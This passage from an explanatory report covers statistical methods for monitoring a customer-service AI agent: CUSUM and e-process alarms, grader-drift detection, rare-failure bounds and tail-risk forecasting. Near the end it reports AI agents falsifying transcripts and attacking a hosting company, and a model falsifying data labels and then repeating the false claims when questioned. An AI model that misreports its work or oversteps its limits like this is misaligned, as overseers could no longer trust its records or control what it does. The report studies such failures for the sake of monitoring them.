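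At a 15% failure rate, the score rises by an average of 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 = 0.0122 per episode. Dividing 4 by this gives a delay of about 330 graded episodes, or a little over three weeks. This overstates the delay because the floor cancels some of the downward steps. With the floor included, the delay is about 260 episodes, and an unchanged agent sets off a false alarm about once every 5,400 episodes.

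| Chart | Signals at | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 17 failures in a week | 49 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| CUSUM | Score of 4 | 54 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| Shewhart | 20 failures in a week | 505 weeks | 9.4 weeks |
| EWMA, a = 0.25 | Running score below 86.6% | about 600 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| CUSUM | Score of 6.2 | about 530 weeks | 4.4 weeks |

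The CUSUM detects deterioration only slightly faster than the Shewhart chart if the shop can tolerate a false alarm every year, but twice as fast if it can tolerate only one every ten years. With any method, reducing false alarms eventually means slower detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that each false-alarm rate has a minimum possible delay, which the CUSUM approaches when false alarms are very rare.

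The right threshold depends on how harmful late detection is compared with a false alarm. After a fall to 85%, the agent fails on 100 more requests a week. Raising the threshold from 4 to 6.2 would therefore mean about 180 more failed requests each time the agent got worse, but roughly nine fewer false investigations a decade. Grading more episodes allows both faster detection and fewer false alarms. With 200 grades a week and a threshold of 4.7, the delay would be 1.6 weeks, with a false alarm still about once a year.

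### When the chart has the wrong settings

All these figures depend on the shop knowing the normal failure rate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats estimating a score's normal behaviour as a separate step before monitoring begins. If the shop sets its CUSUM for a rate of 10% when the true rate has always been 11%, the CUSUM will raise a false alarm about every 20 weeks instead of every 54. An error of this size is likely, because even after six weeks of grading the shop's estimate would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.

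The chart can also be set for a larger change than the one that occurs. If the failure rate rises only to 12%, the score falls slightly on average, because passes lower it more than failures raise it. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to decide when an agent should retire a stored memory, discusses this case and cites a published theorem that the delay is infinite, but questions the proof. The shop's delay would be finite, because a chance run of failures would eventually raise the score to 4, but that would take about nine weeks.

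In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), settings chosen for one model didn't transfer to others. The study developed a CUSUM rule for detecting drift in conversations with GPT-4o-mini, then applied it unchanged to two other models. Within 33 turns, it detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another measure detected 11 and 16 respectively, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that hadn't drifted. The shop should therefore recalculate its settings when it changes the agent or the grader.

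Grades that depend on each other also cause false alarms. Pan and colleagues recommend sequential change detection for AI systems but warn that events in a live stream often aren't independent. If a payment outage ruins ten graded episodes in a row, the CUSUM rises from zero to 4.05 and signals, even though the agent hasn't deteriorated.

### Allowing for harder cases

The same CUSUM would also signal if complex requests rose from 20% to 40% of the work, because failures would rise to 15% with no change in the agent. Similarly, a surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths. In 2000 the statistician Stefan Steiner and colleagues published a risk-adjusted CUSUM for heart surgery, in which each step depends on the patient's risk of death as predicted before the operation.

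Let r be the predicted chance of failure, and R the factor by which the chart assumes the odds of failure have risen. The steps are

failure: add ln[R/(1 − r + Rr)]

success: subtract ln(1 − r + Rr).

For the shop, R = 1.7 corresponds to a rise in failures from 10% to 15% at the usual mix of requests.

| Request | Predicted failure rate | Step for a failure | Step for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5% | +0.50 | −0.03 |
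| Complex | 30% | +0.34 | −0.19 |

A failure on a simple request raises the score more than a failure on a complex one, because it is more surprising, and a pass on a complex request lowers the score more than a pass on a simple one. If complex requests double and the agent handles each kind as well as before, the average step remains negative. With a threshold of 4, the chart would then signal only about once every 35 weeks, instead of within three weeks.

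The adjustment is only as accurate as the predicted risks. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a way to monitor such predictions for loans. The method takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether they occurred among the loans the model had rated risky. A recession that raises every borrower's risk by the same proportion wouldn't trigger an alarm, but a model that no longer separated good loans from bad ones would. The shop could likewise check whether its failures still occur mostly on requests it had classed as complex.

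### Alarms that stay valid at every look

A CUSUM with a threshold of 4 has roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm during the 12 weeks, and over many years a false alarm is nearly certain. An e-process can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5% for as long as the agent runs, even if the shop checks after every grade.

This method works like a bet by a gambler who suspects that the failure rate has risen from 10% to 15%. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. Every failure multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and every pass multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944. If the failure rate is still 10%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the stake in a fair bet like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The shop can therefore signal deterioration when the stake reaches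 20.

The logarithms of these multipliers are the CUSUM's steps, but the stake can keep shrinking, whereas the CUSUM never drops below zero. If the agent is already failing 15% of the time when the betting starts, the average delay is about 260 graded episodes, the same as for the CUSUM. But if the agent first works normally for six weeks, the stake shrinks to about 0.0015, and after a decline in week 7 it takes almost eight weeks to reach 20.

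One remedy is to start a new bet each week with a small part of the original stake. If the bet that starts in week k receives 1/[k(k + 1)] of the stake, the parts never exceed the original stake in total, so the 5% guarantee still holds. The bet that starts in week 7 has a stake of 1/56 and takes just under six weeks to reach 20. This is still more than twice the CUSUM's delay, and later bets take longer because their stakes are smaller. Farran's monitor, which also uses an e-process, detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives but took much longer when the drift was local.

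A confidence sequence applies the same idea to an estimate. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one planned look, while a 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every grade, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. After 1,200 grades, the shop's ordinary interval would be plus or minus 1.7 points, compared with about plus or minus 2.6 for a standard confidence sequence tuned to be narrowest at that point. It suits a shop that wants to publish a running success rate and stop grading whenever the interval is narrow enough. It reacts slowly to a recent decline because it estimates the average to date.

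For a refund agent, the CUSUM is probably the better choice, because a false alarm takes only a few hours to check. A lifetime guarantee against false alarms is worth the longer delay in detecting deterioration when an alarm has serious consequences, such as ending a contract with the agent's supplier.

### Separating the agent from the grader

Li's system uses e-processes to find out whether the product or the model grading it has changed. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The grading model keeps rescoring them as it scores new work. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if their scores move away from the human labels, the grader must have changed.

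A second e-process monitors the new work. If both e-processes raise an alarm within a set window, the system attributes the alarms to a change in the grader, because the alarm about new work is unreliable once the grader has changed. Li tested this with two real changes to the grader. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash made the grading more lenient, and the system correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter grading instructions, it was correct in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second data set of text summaries.

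An older method, the Page–Hinkley detector (a relative of the CUSUM), did worse on the same anchors. It stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the more lenient grader only 8% of the time, and it needed separate data to set its threshold.

The rule is weak when the agent and the grader change together, because Li's system will attribute the change to the grader alone. The anchors can also go out of date. If the shop's anchors contain no furniture returns, a grader that becomes too lenient only on furniture won't set off the alarm.

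Li also found that when a mild decline affected only one topic, separate monitors for each topic detected it, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did, even with the more expensive grader checking 30% of the items. This is a reason for the shop to keep a separate chart for furniture returns, although with few grades a week that chart would be slow to reveal a decline.

Most of these methods assume that the agent stays the same until the change they are meant to detect. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) instead addresses services whose owners deliberately replace the model, in this case a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Each configuration has its own permitted miss rate, and the alarm tests whether every configuration so far has stayed within its limit. The false-alarm guarantee therefore covers the whole deployment, including the replacements.

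### Watching for changes before the grades fall

Some monitors don't use grades. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on the probabilities that commercially served models assigned to their next words. Each check compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them. Hourly testing at the 5% significance level would produce about 440 false signals a year for each service, so the study reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

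It still found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven providers. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The providers Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The checks can detect a silent update within about a day, but they can't show whether it made the model worse. The shop could replay some past requests when the checks signal a change.

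Other researchers apply the CUSUM within a single episode. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a method that learns normal behaviour from records of successful episodes, without needing examples of failure, and raises an alarm when surprising behaviour accumulates. Such an alarm could stop a refund before the agent pays it, whereas the shop's weekly chart can only prevent later mistakes.

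### MarginLab's tracker for Claude Code

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the companies that make AI models, runs a public tracker meant to detect drops in Claude Code's performance. It started the tracker after Anthropic's report on the 2025 server faults. Every day, Claude Code attempts 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software-engineering problems. The tracker runs the same command-line program that customers use, so it can detect faults in that program as well as in the model.

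In late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about four percentage points over the previous month, from a baseline of 58%. The result prompted a long discussion on Hacker News, which the site frontpage reproduces. MarginLab's method, as commenters quoted it, treats each run as an independent pass or fail. It calculates 95% intervals for the past day, week and month, and reports a significant difference in any of these periods.

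Suppose the monthly figure was 54% and came from 655 runs. If the baseline is exactly 58% and the runs are independent, the standard error is 1.9 points. A fall of more than 3.8 points is significant, so this four-point fall is only just significant.

One commenter objected that the baseline is itself an estimate. If it also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the four-point fall would not be significant. The baseline would need about 5,500 runs for the fall to remain significant. At 50 runs a day, that would take 110 days, but the model in use, Claude Opus 4.5, had been available for only about two months.

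A later version of the tracker seems to have the same problem. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it requires a change of 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The first figure is almost exactly the sampling error of 50 runs, so it makes no allowance for error in the baseline. The other two are smaller than the 5.2 and 2.6 that the usual formula gives.

Repeating the same tasks helps the tracker detect a decline. If Claude Code attempts the same 50 tasks every day, comparing one month with another is a paired comparison, so the ordinary formula overstates the error. If differences in difficulty between tasks account for half the variance, the standard error of the difference drops from 2.7 points to 1.9, and the four-point fall is significant again, even allowing for uncertainty in the baseline. However, the conclusion would apply only to those 50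 tasks, not to coding in general.

Runs on the same day may also share conditions such as an overloaded server. Because of the design effect described earlier, even a correlation of 0.02 among a day's 50 runs would double the variance, which could cancel the benefit of repeating the tasks.

The method as quoted also does not correct for repeated testing. An unchanged agent would have a 79% chance of at least one statistically significant daily result in 30 days, even without counting the weekly and monthly tests. Together, these problems make the January result a reason to investigate, but weak evidence of a decline.

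Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a problem in the program around the model on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. This problem doesn't confirm the monthly result. Testing over those three days made up only 150 of the 655 runs, so the pass rate on those days would have had to be about 40% to lower the monthly average by four points. One commenter mentioned a daily rate of 50%, which is well within the daily margin of 14 points.

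A co-author of the original SWE-bench suggested running 300 tasks 5 or 10 times each per day. MarginLab's developer has put the cost of the current 50 daily runs at $100 to $150 at Anthropic's standard prices, so the larger test would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Without more runs, even a better alarm, such as a CUSUM, would be slow. If it raised one false alarm a year, it would take about 20 days on average to detect a fall from 58% to 54%, even with an exact baseline and independent runs.

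## Estimating the rate of rare, severe failures

An alarm such as the CUSUM can only react to graded failures. After 12 weeks, the shop may have 1,200 grades without one severe failure. The observed rate is zero, but the agent may still cause a severe failure occasionally.

### The rule of three

If each episode has a probability λ of being a severe failure, and episodes are independent, the chance that n graded episodes contain none is (1 − λ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the λ for which this chance is 5%. At any higher rate, the shop would have found a severe failure more than 95% of the time. Therefore

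(1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − λ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small λ, ln(1 − λ) is almost exactly −λ, which gives the rule of three:

λ ≈ 3/n.

For 1,200 clean episodes, the limit is 3/1,200, or 0.25%. At that rate, the agent would cause about 60 severe failures in 24,000 episodes, and all of them could be among the 95% of episodes that nobody graded.

If the grader does find severe failures, the same reasoning gives higher limits.

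| Severe failures in 1,200 grades | 95% upper limit | Severe failures in 24,000 episodes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 60 |
| 1 | 0.40% | 95 |
| 2 | 0.52% | 126 |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 graded episodes without a severe failure. That would take almost six years at 100 grades a week, or 15 weeks if the shop graded every episode. The agent would also need a true rate well below the limit to be likely to pass. It would pass only 5% of the time if its true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, and 74% of the time if it were 1 in 100,000.

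These figures assume that the grader catches every severe failure. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(sn). With a grader that catches 80%, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 37,500 clean episodes.

Automatic screening can still help because it covers far more episodes. Suppose the shop runs the check described earlier, which flags 80% of severe failures, on all 24,000 episodes. An expert reads every flagged episode and finds no severe failures. The upper limit on the rate of severe failures is then 3/(0.80 × 24,000), or about 1 in 6,400, compared with 1 in 400 from the random sample. But this limit depends on the check catching 80% of severe failures. If that figure came from testing the check on only 20 invented failures, the true share could be as low as 58%, which would raise the limit to about 1 in 4,600. Real severe failures may also be harder to spot than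 invented ones.

### How small rates add up

A rate of 1 in 10,000 may sound negligible, but the chance of at least one severe failure in n episodes is

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

Over the shop's 24,000 episodes, the chance of at least one severe failure is 91%, and the expected number is 2.4. To keep that chance below 5% over the 12 weeks, the agent would need a severe failure rate of about 1 in 470,000. Demonstrating that rate would take 1.4 million episodes without a severe failure, or more than 13 years of the agent's work.

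The same arithmetic explains why some industries set limits that look extreme. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a critical system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*), and each aircraft has many such systems.

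### Weighing failures by their harm

Severity weighting gives each kind of failure a number for the harm it does, usually in money. The expected loss per episode is then the sum, over all kinds of failure, of each kind's probability times its harm.

Suppose ordinary failures happen in 10% of episodes and cost the shop $20 each in staff time and goodwill. Severe failures happen in 1 episode in 10,000 and cost $50,000 each. The expected loss is

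0.10 × $20 + 0.0001 × $50,000 = $2 + $5 = $7 per episode.

Severe failures therefore account for 71% of the expected loss, although they make up only one failure in a thousand. A record of 1,200 graded episodes has only an 11% chance of containing at least one. In the other 89% of cases, the shop would estimate its loss at about $2 per episode, compared with about $44 if the record contained one severe failure. The estimates would average $7 over many such records, but the shop has only one, so its estimate will be far too low or far too high.

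The result also depends on the cost assigned to a severe failure. Severe failures would make up 20% of the expected loss at $5,000 each and 96% at $500,000 each, so the shop should publish the costs it has assumed along with the total.

Expected loss can be the same for frequent small harms and rare large ones. An agent that failed on 35% of requests at $20 each, and never did anything worse, would also have an expected loss of $7. Most owners would want to tell the two agents apart, which other measures make possible.

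| Measure | Meaning | Refund agent | Clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Average over all episodes | $7 | $7 |
| Value at risk (1%) | Loss that at most 1% of episodes exceed | $20 | $20 |
| Conditional value at risk (1%) | Average loss in the worst 1% of episodes | $520 | $20 |
| Worst-case loss | Largest loss that one episode can cause | $50,000 | $20 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of how bad the worst episodes are, whereas value at risk gives only the loss at the edge of that group. For the refund agent, the worst 1% of episodes consists of the 0.01% that are severe and another 0.99% that are ordinary failures, so

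CVaR = (0.0001 × $50,000 + 0.0099 × $20)/0.01 = $520.

The shop can calculate the same measure for weeks. An average week costs $14,000, but the worst 5% of weeks average about $73,000 because some of them contain two severe failures. The $73,000 figure is more useful for deciding how much money to hold in reserve.

CVaR doesn't solve the problem of missing data. If the 1,200 grades contain no severe failure, the estimated CVaR is $20. Worst-case loss is easier to establish because it depends on what the agent is able to do. It ignores probability, so it is the same whether severe failures happen once in 10,000 episodes or once in a billion. But the shop can lower it directly. If the payment tool refuses any refund above $500, the shop knows that no single refund can lose more than that, however few episodes it has graded.

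### Why testing alone falls short

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) illustrates these limits with a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

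Repairing each bug and projecting the improvement forward still takes too long when the required failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

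Littlewood and Strigini also put the argument in Bayesian terms. If an observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean episodes the chance that the next m are clean is

n/(n + m).

So even if the shop had graded all 24,000 episodes and found no severe failure, this formula would give only a 50% chance of another 12 clean weeks. With 1,200 clean grades, the chance is about 5%. The starting assumption is pessimistic, because it gives high failure rates as much weight as low ones. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble with it, but reply that quibbles can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

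The best-known modern version concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard. It assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test has to show | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
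| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than human drivers', with 80% power | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. More common events require far fewer miles. With no failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

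Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the conclusion, claiming that validating a target for fatal crashes typically takes only millions of miles, although his own figure for Sweden is 1.9 billion. The rule of three doesn't support his claim for American death rates, because three million miles without a death would leave an upper limit of 100 deaths per 100 million miles, about 90 times the human average.

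These arguments limit what a given amount of testing can show, but they don't set one limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that others had credited them with fixed limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that they had never proposed. Butler and Finelli likewise make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The refund agent is one of these. The shop could replay 30,000 requests in a test environment within days, if it could afford to grade them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that when testing becomes this easy, the main doubt is whether the test environment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. If the simulated customers never try to trick the agent, a million replays won't show how often real customers trick it.

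### Evidence from outside the test

A Bayesian analysis can reach a strong conclusion from a short test if it starts with strong prior evidence. Under the formula above, a 90% chance of 12 clean weeks requires evidence equivalent to 216,000 clean episodes. The shop's grades supply 1,200 of these, so the prior evidence has to supply the other 214,800.

A supplier's past success adds less evidence than people expect. If a development method has produced n safe products in n attempts, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that the next product is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has an 8% chance of being unsafe. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. It is also hard to demonstrate ultra-high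 reliability through statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recognises this difficulty but still highly recommends such testing for the most critical systems.

Evidence that a particular failure can't happen is more promising. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article recommends treating such evidence separately, using it to estimate the probability that a system is free of a fault, because proofs and inspections don't measure a failure rate. For example, the shop could let the payment tool send money only to the card that paid for the order. An engineer can inspect the short program that enforces this rule far more thoroughly than they can inspect a language model. The program could still contain a mistake, and it wouldn't prevent other severe failures, such as revealing a customer's address.

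### Near misses

The shop can also count events that come close to severe failures and happen more often. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because about a million miles would be enough to test the crash rate, and seat belts and air bags will keep most crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. Martyn Thomas replied that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

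The calculation splits the rare probability into two larger ones:

P(severe failure) = P(near miss) × P(severe failure, given a near miss).

Suppose the agent tries to send a refund to the wrong account in 6 of the 1,200 graded episodes, and a later check stops the refund each time. If the check lets 1 in 50 of these refunds through, the estimated rate of misdirected refunds is 0.5% × 2%, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling error in the six near misses alone gives a range from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 4,600. This range is much narrower than the one from the rule of three, but it depends on the 1-in-50 figure and leaves out severe failures that happen without a near miss of this kind.

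Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the probabilities of passing a series of levels, each closer to the rare event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift computation toward unfinished answers that seem, based on the model's internal signals, to be heading for harm. In their experiments, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. An agent's owner could similarly copy an episode several times at the point where it starts to go wrong, provided the copies run in a test environment.

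### Stress tests and reweighting

Stress testing makes severe failures more common so that a team can study them. Pan and colleagues list several ways to do this for AI, including hostile inputs and deliberately injected errors. The failure rate in such a test greatly overestimates the rate in ordinary work, but importance sampling can correct it by weighting each result by its probability in ordinary work divided by its probability in the test. Inverse-probability weighting makes a similar correction when complaints are overrepresented among the graded episodes.

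Suppose 1% of customers ask for a refund to a new bank account. The shop replays 1,000 such requests and finds 8 severe failures, a rate of 0.8%. These requests therefore contribute 0.008% (1% × 0.8%) to the overall rate, or 8 severe failures per 100,000 episodes. With ordinary sampling, the shop would need about 100,000 episodes to find as many. But if the other 99% of requests have a severe-failure rate of 1 in 50,000, they add another 2 failures per 100,000 episodes, which this test would miss.

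Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the method to a model's answers. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal signals, which makes harmful answers more likely. They then average

h × p/q

over the unsafe version's answers, where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of that answer under the original model and q its probability under the unsafe one. The results matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that level the comparison is rough, because the ordinary estimates used 10,000 samples per query. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would not appear at all in 37% of such sets.

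Their work also shows how much a single attempt can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful queries once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each query 10,000 times with random sampling, at least one answer was flagged as harmful for 74% of them. False flags could explain some of the increase, since a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one for 63% of queries even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what customers will encounter.

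Reweighting fails when the stress test rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in normal use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few examples that appear then get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found that importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest events, because the search found no input that triggered them. A stress test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the harmful answers it finds to calculate a lower limit on their probability for a given prompt. This limit can prove that a model is too dangerous to use, but not that it is safe.

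### Extrapolating from the riskiest test cases

Stress testing also means causing severe failures on purpose, which may itself be dangerous. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't yet appeared. They give each test query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can differ between queries even when no answer has been harmful, so it measures how close each query came to producing a harmful answer.

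The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
3. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(ln n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Shrinking it by a quarter again gives a forecast of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the riskiest query in 10,000. Repeating the step gives about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

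If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the earlier formula for accumulated risk with a different probability for each query.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a separate model write 100,000 queries for each substance. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because the team could calculate it without generating any answers.

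The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The true probabilities were mostly tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but a factor of 3,000 matters if an agent handles millions of requests.

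In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of the instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of attempts. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, although a model's answers may not match what it does when it acts freely.

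Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten scores are few, that they never forecast beyond a thousand times the test size, and that they assumed the test and real queries came from the same source. For an agent, the scores are also hard to measure. If the shop replayed 1,000 requests 100 times each to measure elicitation probabilities, it would need 100,000 replays, more than three times the 30,000 clean episodes that would establish a limit of 1 in 10,000 directly. Most requests would still show no failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about an answer with a probability of one in a million, which ten samples will almost never reveal. Extrapolation saves work only if the shop can easily measure how close each episode came to disaster, for example by using the probability that the model gave to a wrong account number.

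Later evidence is less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts labelled toxic in a data set, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

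They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a service that handles ten billion will receive about a hundred. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't predict how the model will respond to these. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues may have done better because one model wrote all their queries for a given substance from the same instruction, so the queries varied much less than those of real users.

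Angell and colleagues keep the extrapolation but replace the specific harmful sentence with their reweighted estimates of harm, and report accurate predictions for unseen queries. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model so that a forecast from a small set of inputs matches the model's highest risk scores on a much larger set, and they block changes that would make it riskier. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. It lowered the worst risks about as much as, or more than, training directly for safety. But the training can improve forecasts only for the kinds of input in its large set, so somebody still has to think of the rare ones or find them.

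## Whether a good record predicts behaviour when the stakes are high

Suppose the shop has so far capped refunds at $500. After 12 good weeks, it also lets the agent settle about 10 claims a week from trade customers, for up to $50,000 each. The manager bases this decision on the 1,200 graded episodes. Since 90% were successes and none was a severe failure, she reasons that the next large claim will probably go well.

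Her argument has five premises:

1. The grades would have revealed the failures that matter.
2. Future episodes will resemble past ones.
3. The agent has not changed.
4. The agent behaves the same whether or not it can tell that someone is grading it.
5. Failures are independent.

If all five premises were true, she would be right. The agent would have about a 90% chance of handling the next claim correctly, and by the rule of three its severe-failure rate would be unlikely to exceed 0.25%. But the premises are harder to defend for large claims than for the small refunds in the record.

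### Failures that the grades miss

A grader can only judge what she can see when she reads the episode. If an agent gives a refund to someone impersonating a customer, the refund may look correct until the real customer complains months later.

The agent's own records may also be wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

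Asking the agent what it did is no substitute for checking. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and sometimes repeated the false claims when Apollo asked about them afterwards.

The best reply is to grade outcomes from records the agent can't change, such as the shop's bank statement. This detects most misdirected payments, but not harm that doesn't appear on the statement, such as telling one trade customer what another pays.

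### Exchangeability

Statisticians call episodes exchangeable if every ordering of the same passes and fails is equally probable. Suppose the manager takes the 1,200 episodes in the record plus the next one, and learns that 121 of the 1,201 failed, but not which ones. If the episodes are exchangeable, the chance that the next one is a failure is 121 in 1,201, or about 10%. If she would think the $50,000 claim more likely than the others to be among the failures, she doesn't regard it as exchangeable with them, and the 90% success rate doesn't apply to it.

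The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that an endless exchangeable series of passes and fails behaves like independent trials with a single unknown success rate. A record can therefore be evidence about the future, because past episodes help to estimate the rate that the next episode shares.

The shop's record already suggests that large claims are different.

| Refund | Episodes graded | Passed | Share of complex requests |
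|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 800 | 736 (92%) | 12% |
| $100 to $500 | 400 | 344 (86%) | 36% |

The six-point gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The mix of requests explains all of it. If all trade claims are complex, the manager should expect the agent's usual 70% on complex requests, even if nothing else about trade claims is new.

She could reply that the agent looks up the order and checks the policy in the same way for $50 or $50,000. If so, trade claims are exchangeable with past complex requests, if not with the whole record. This is a reasonable starting point, but the record can't confirm it, because the largest refund in it was a hundredth of the new limit. Reweighting doesn't help either, because inverse-probability weights need every kind of episode to have had some chance of being graded, and large claims had none. Large claims may also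 attract skilled fraudsters who wouldn't bother to deceive the agent over $50.

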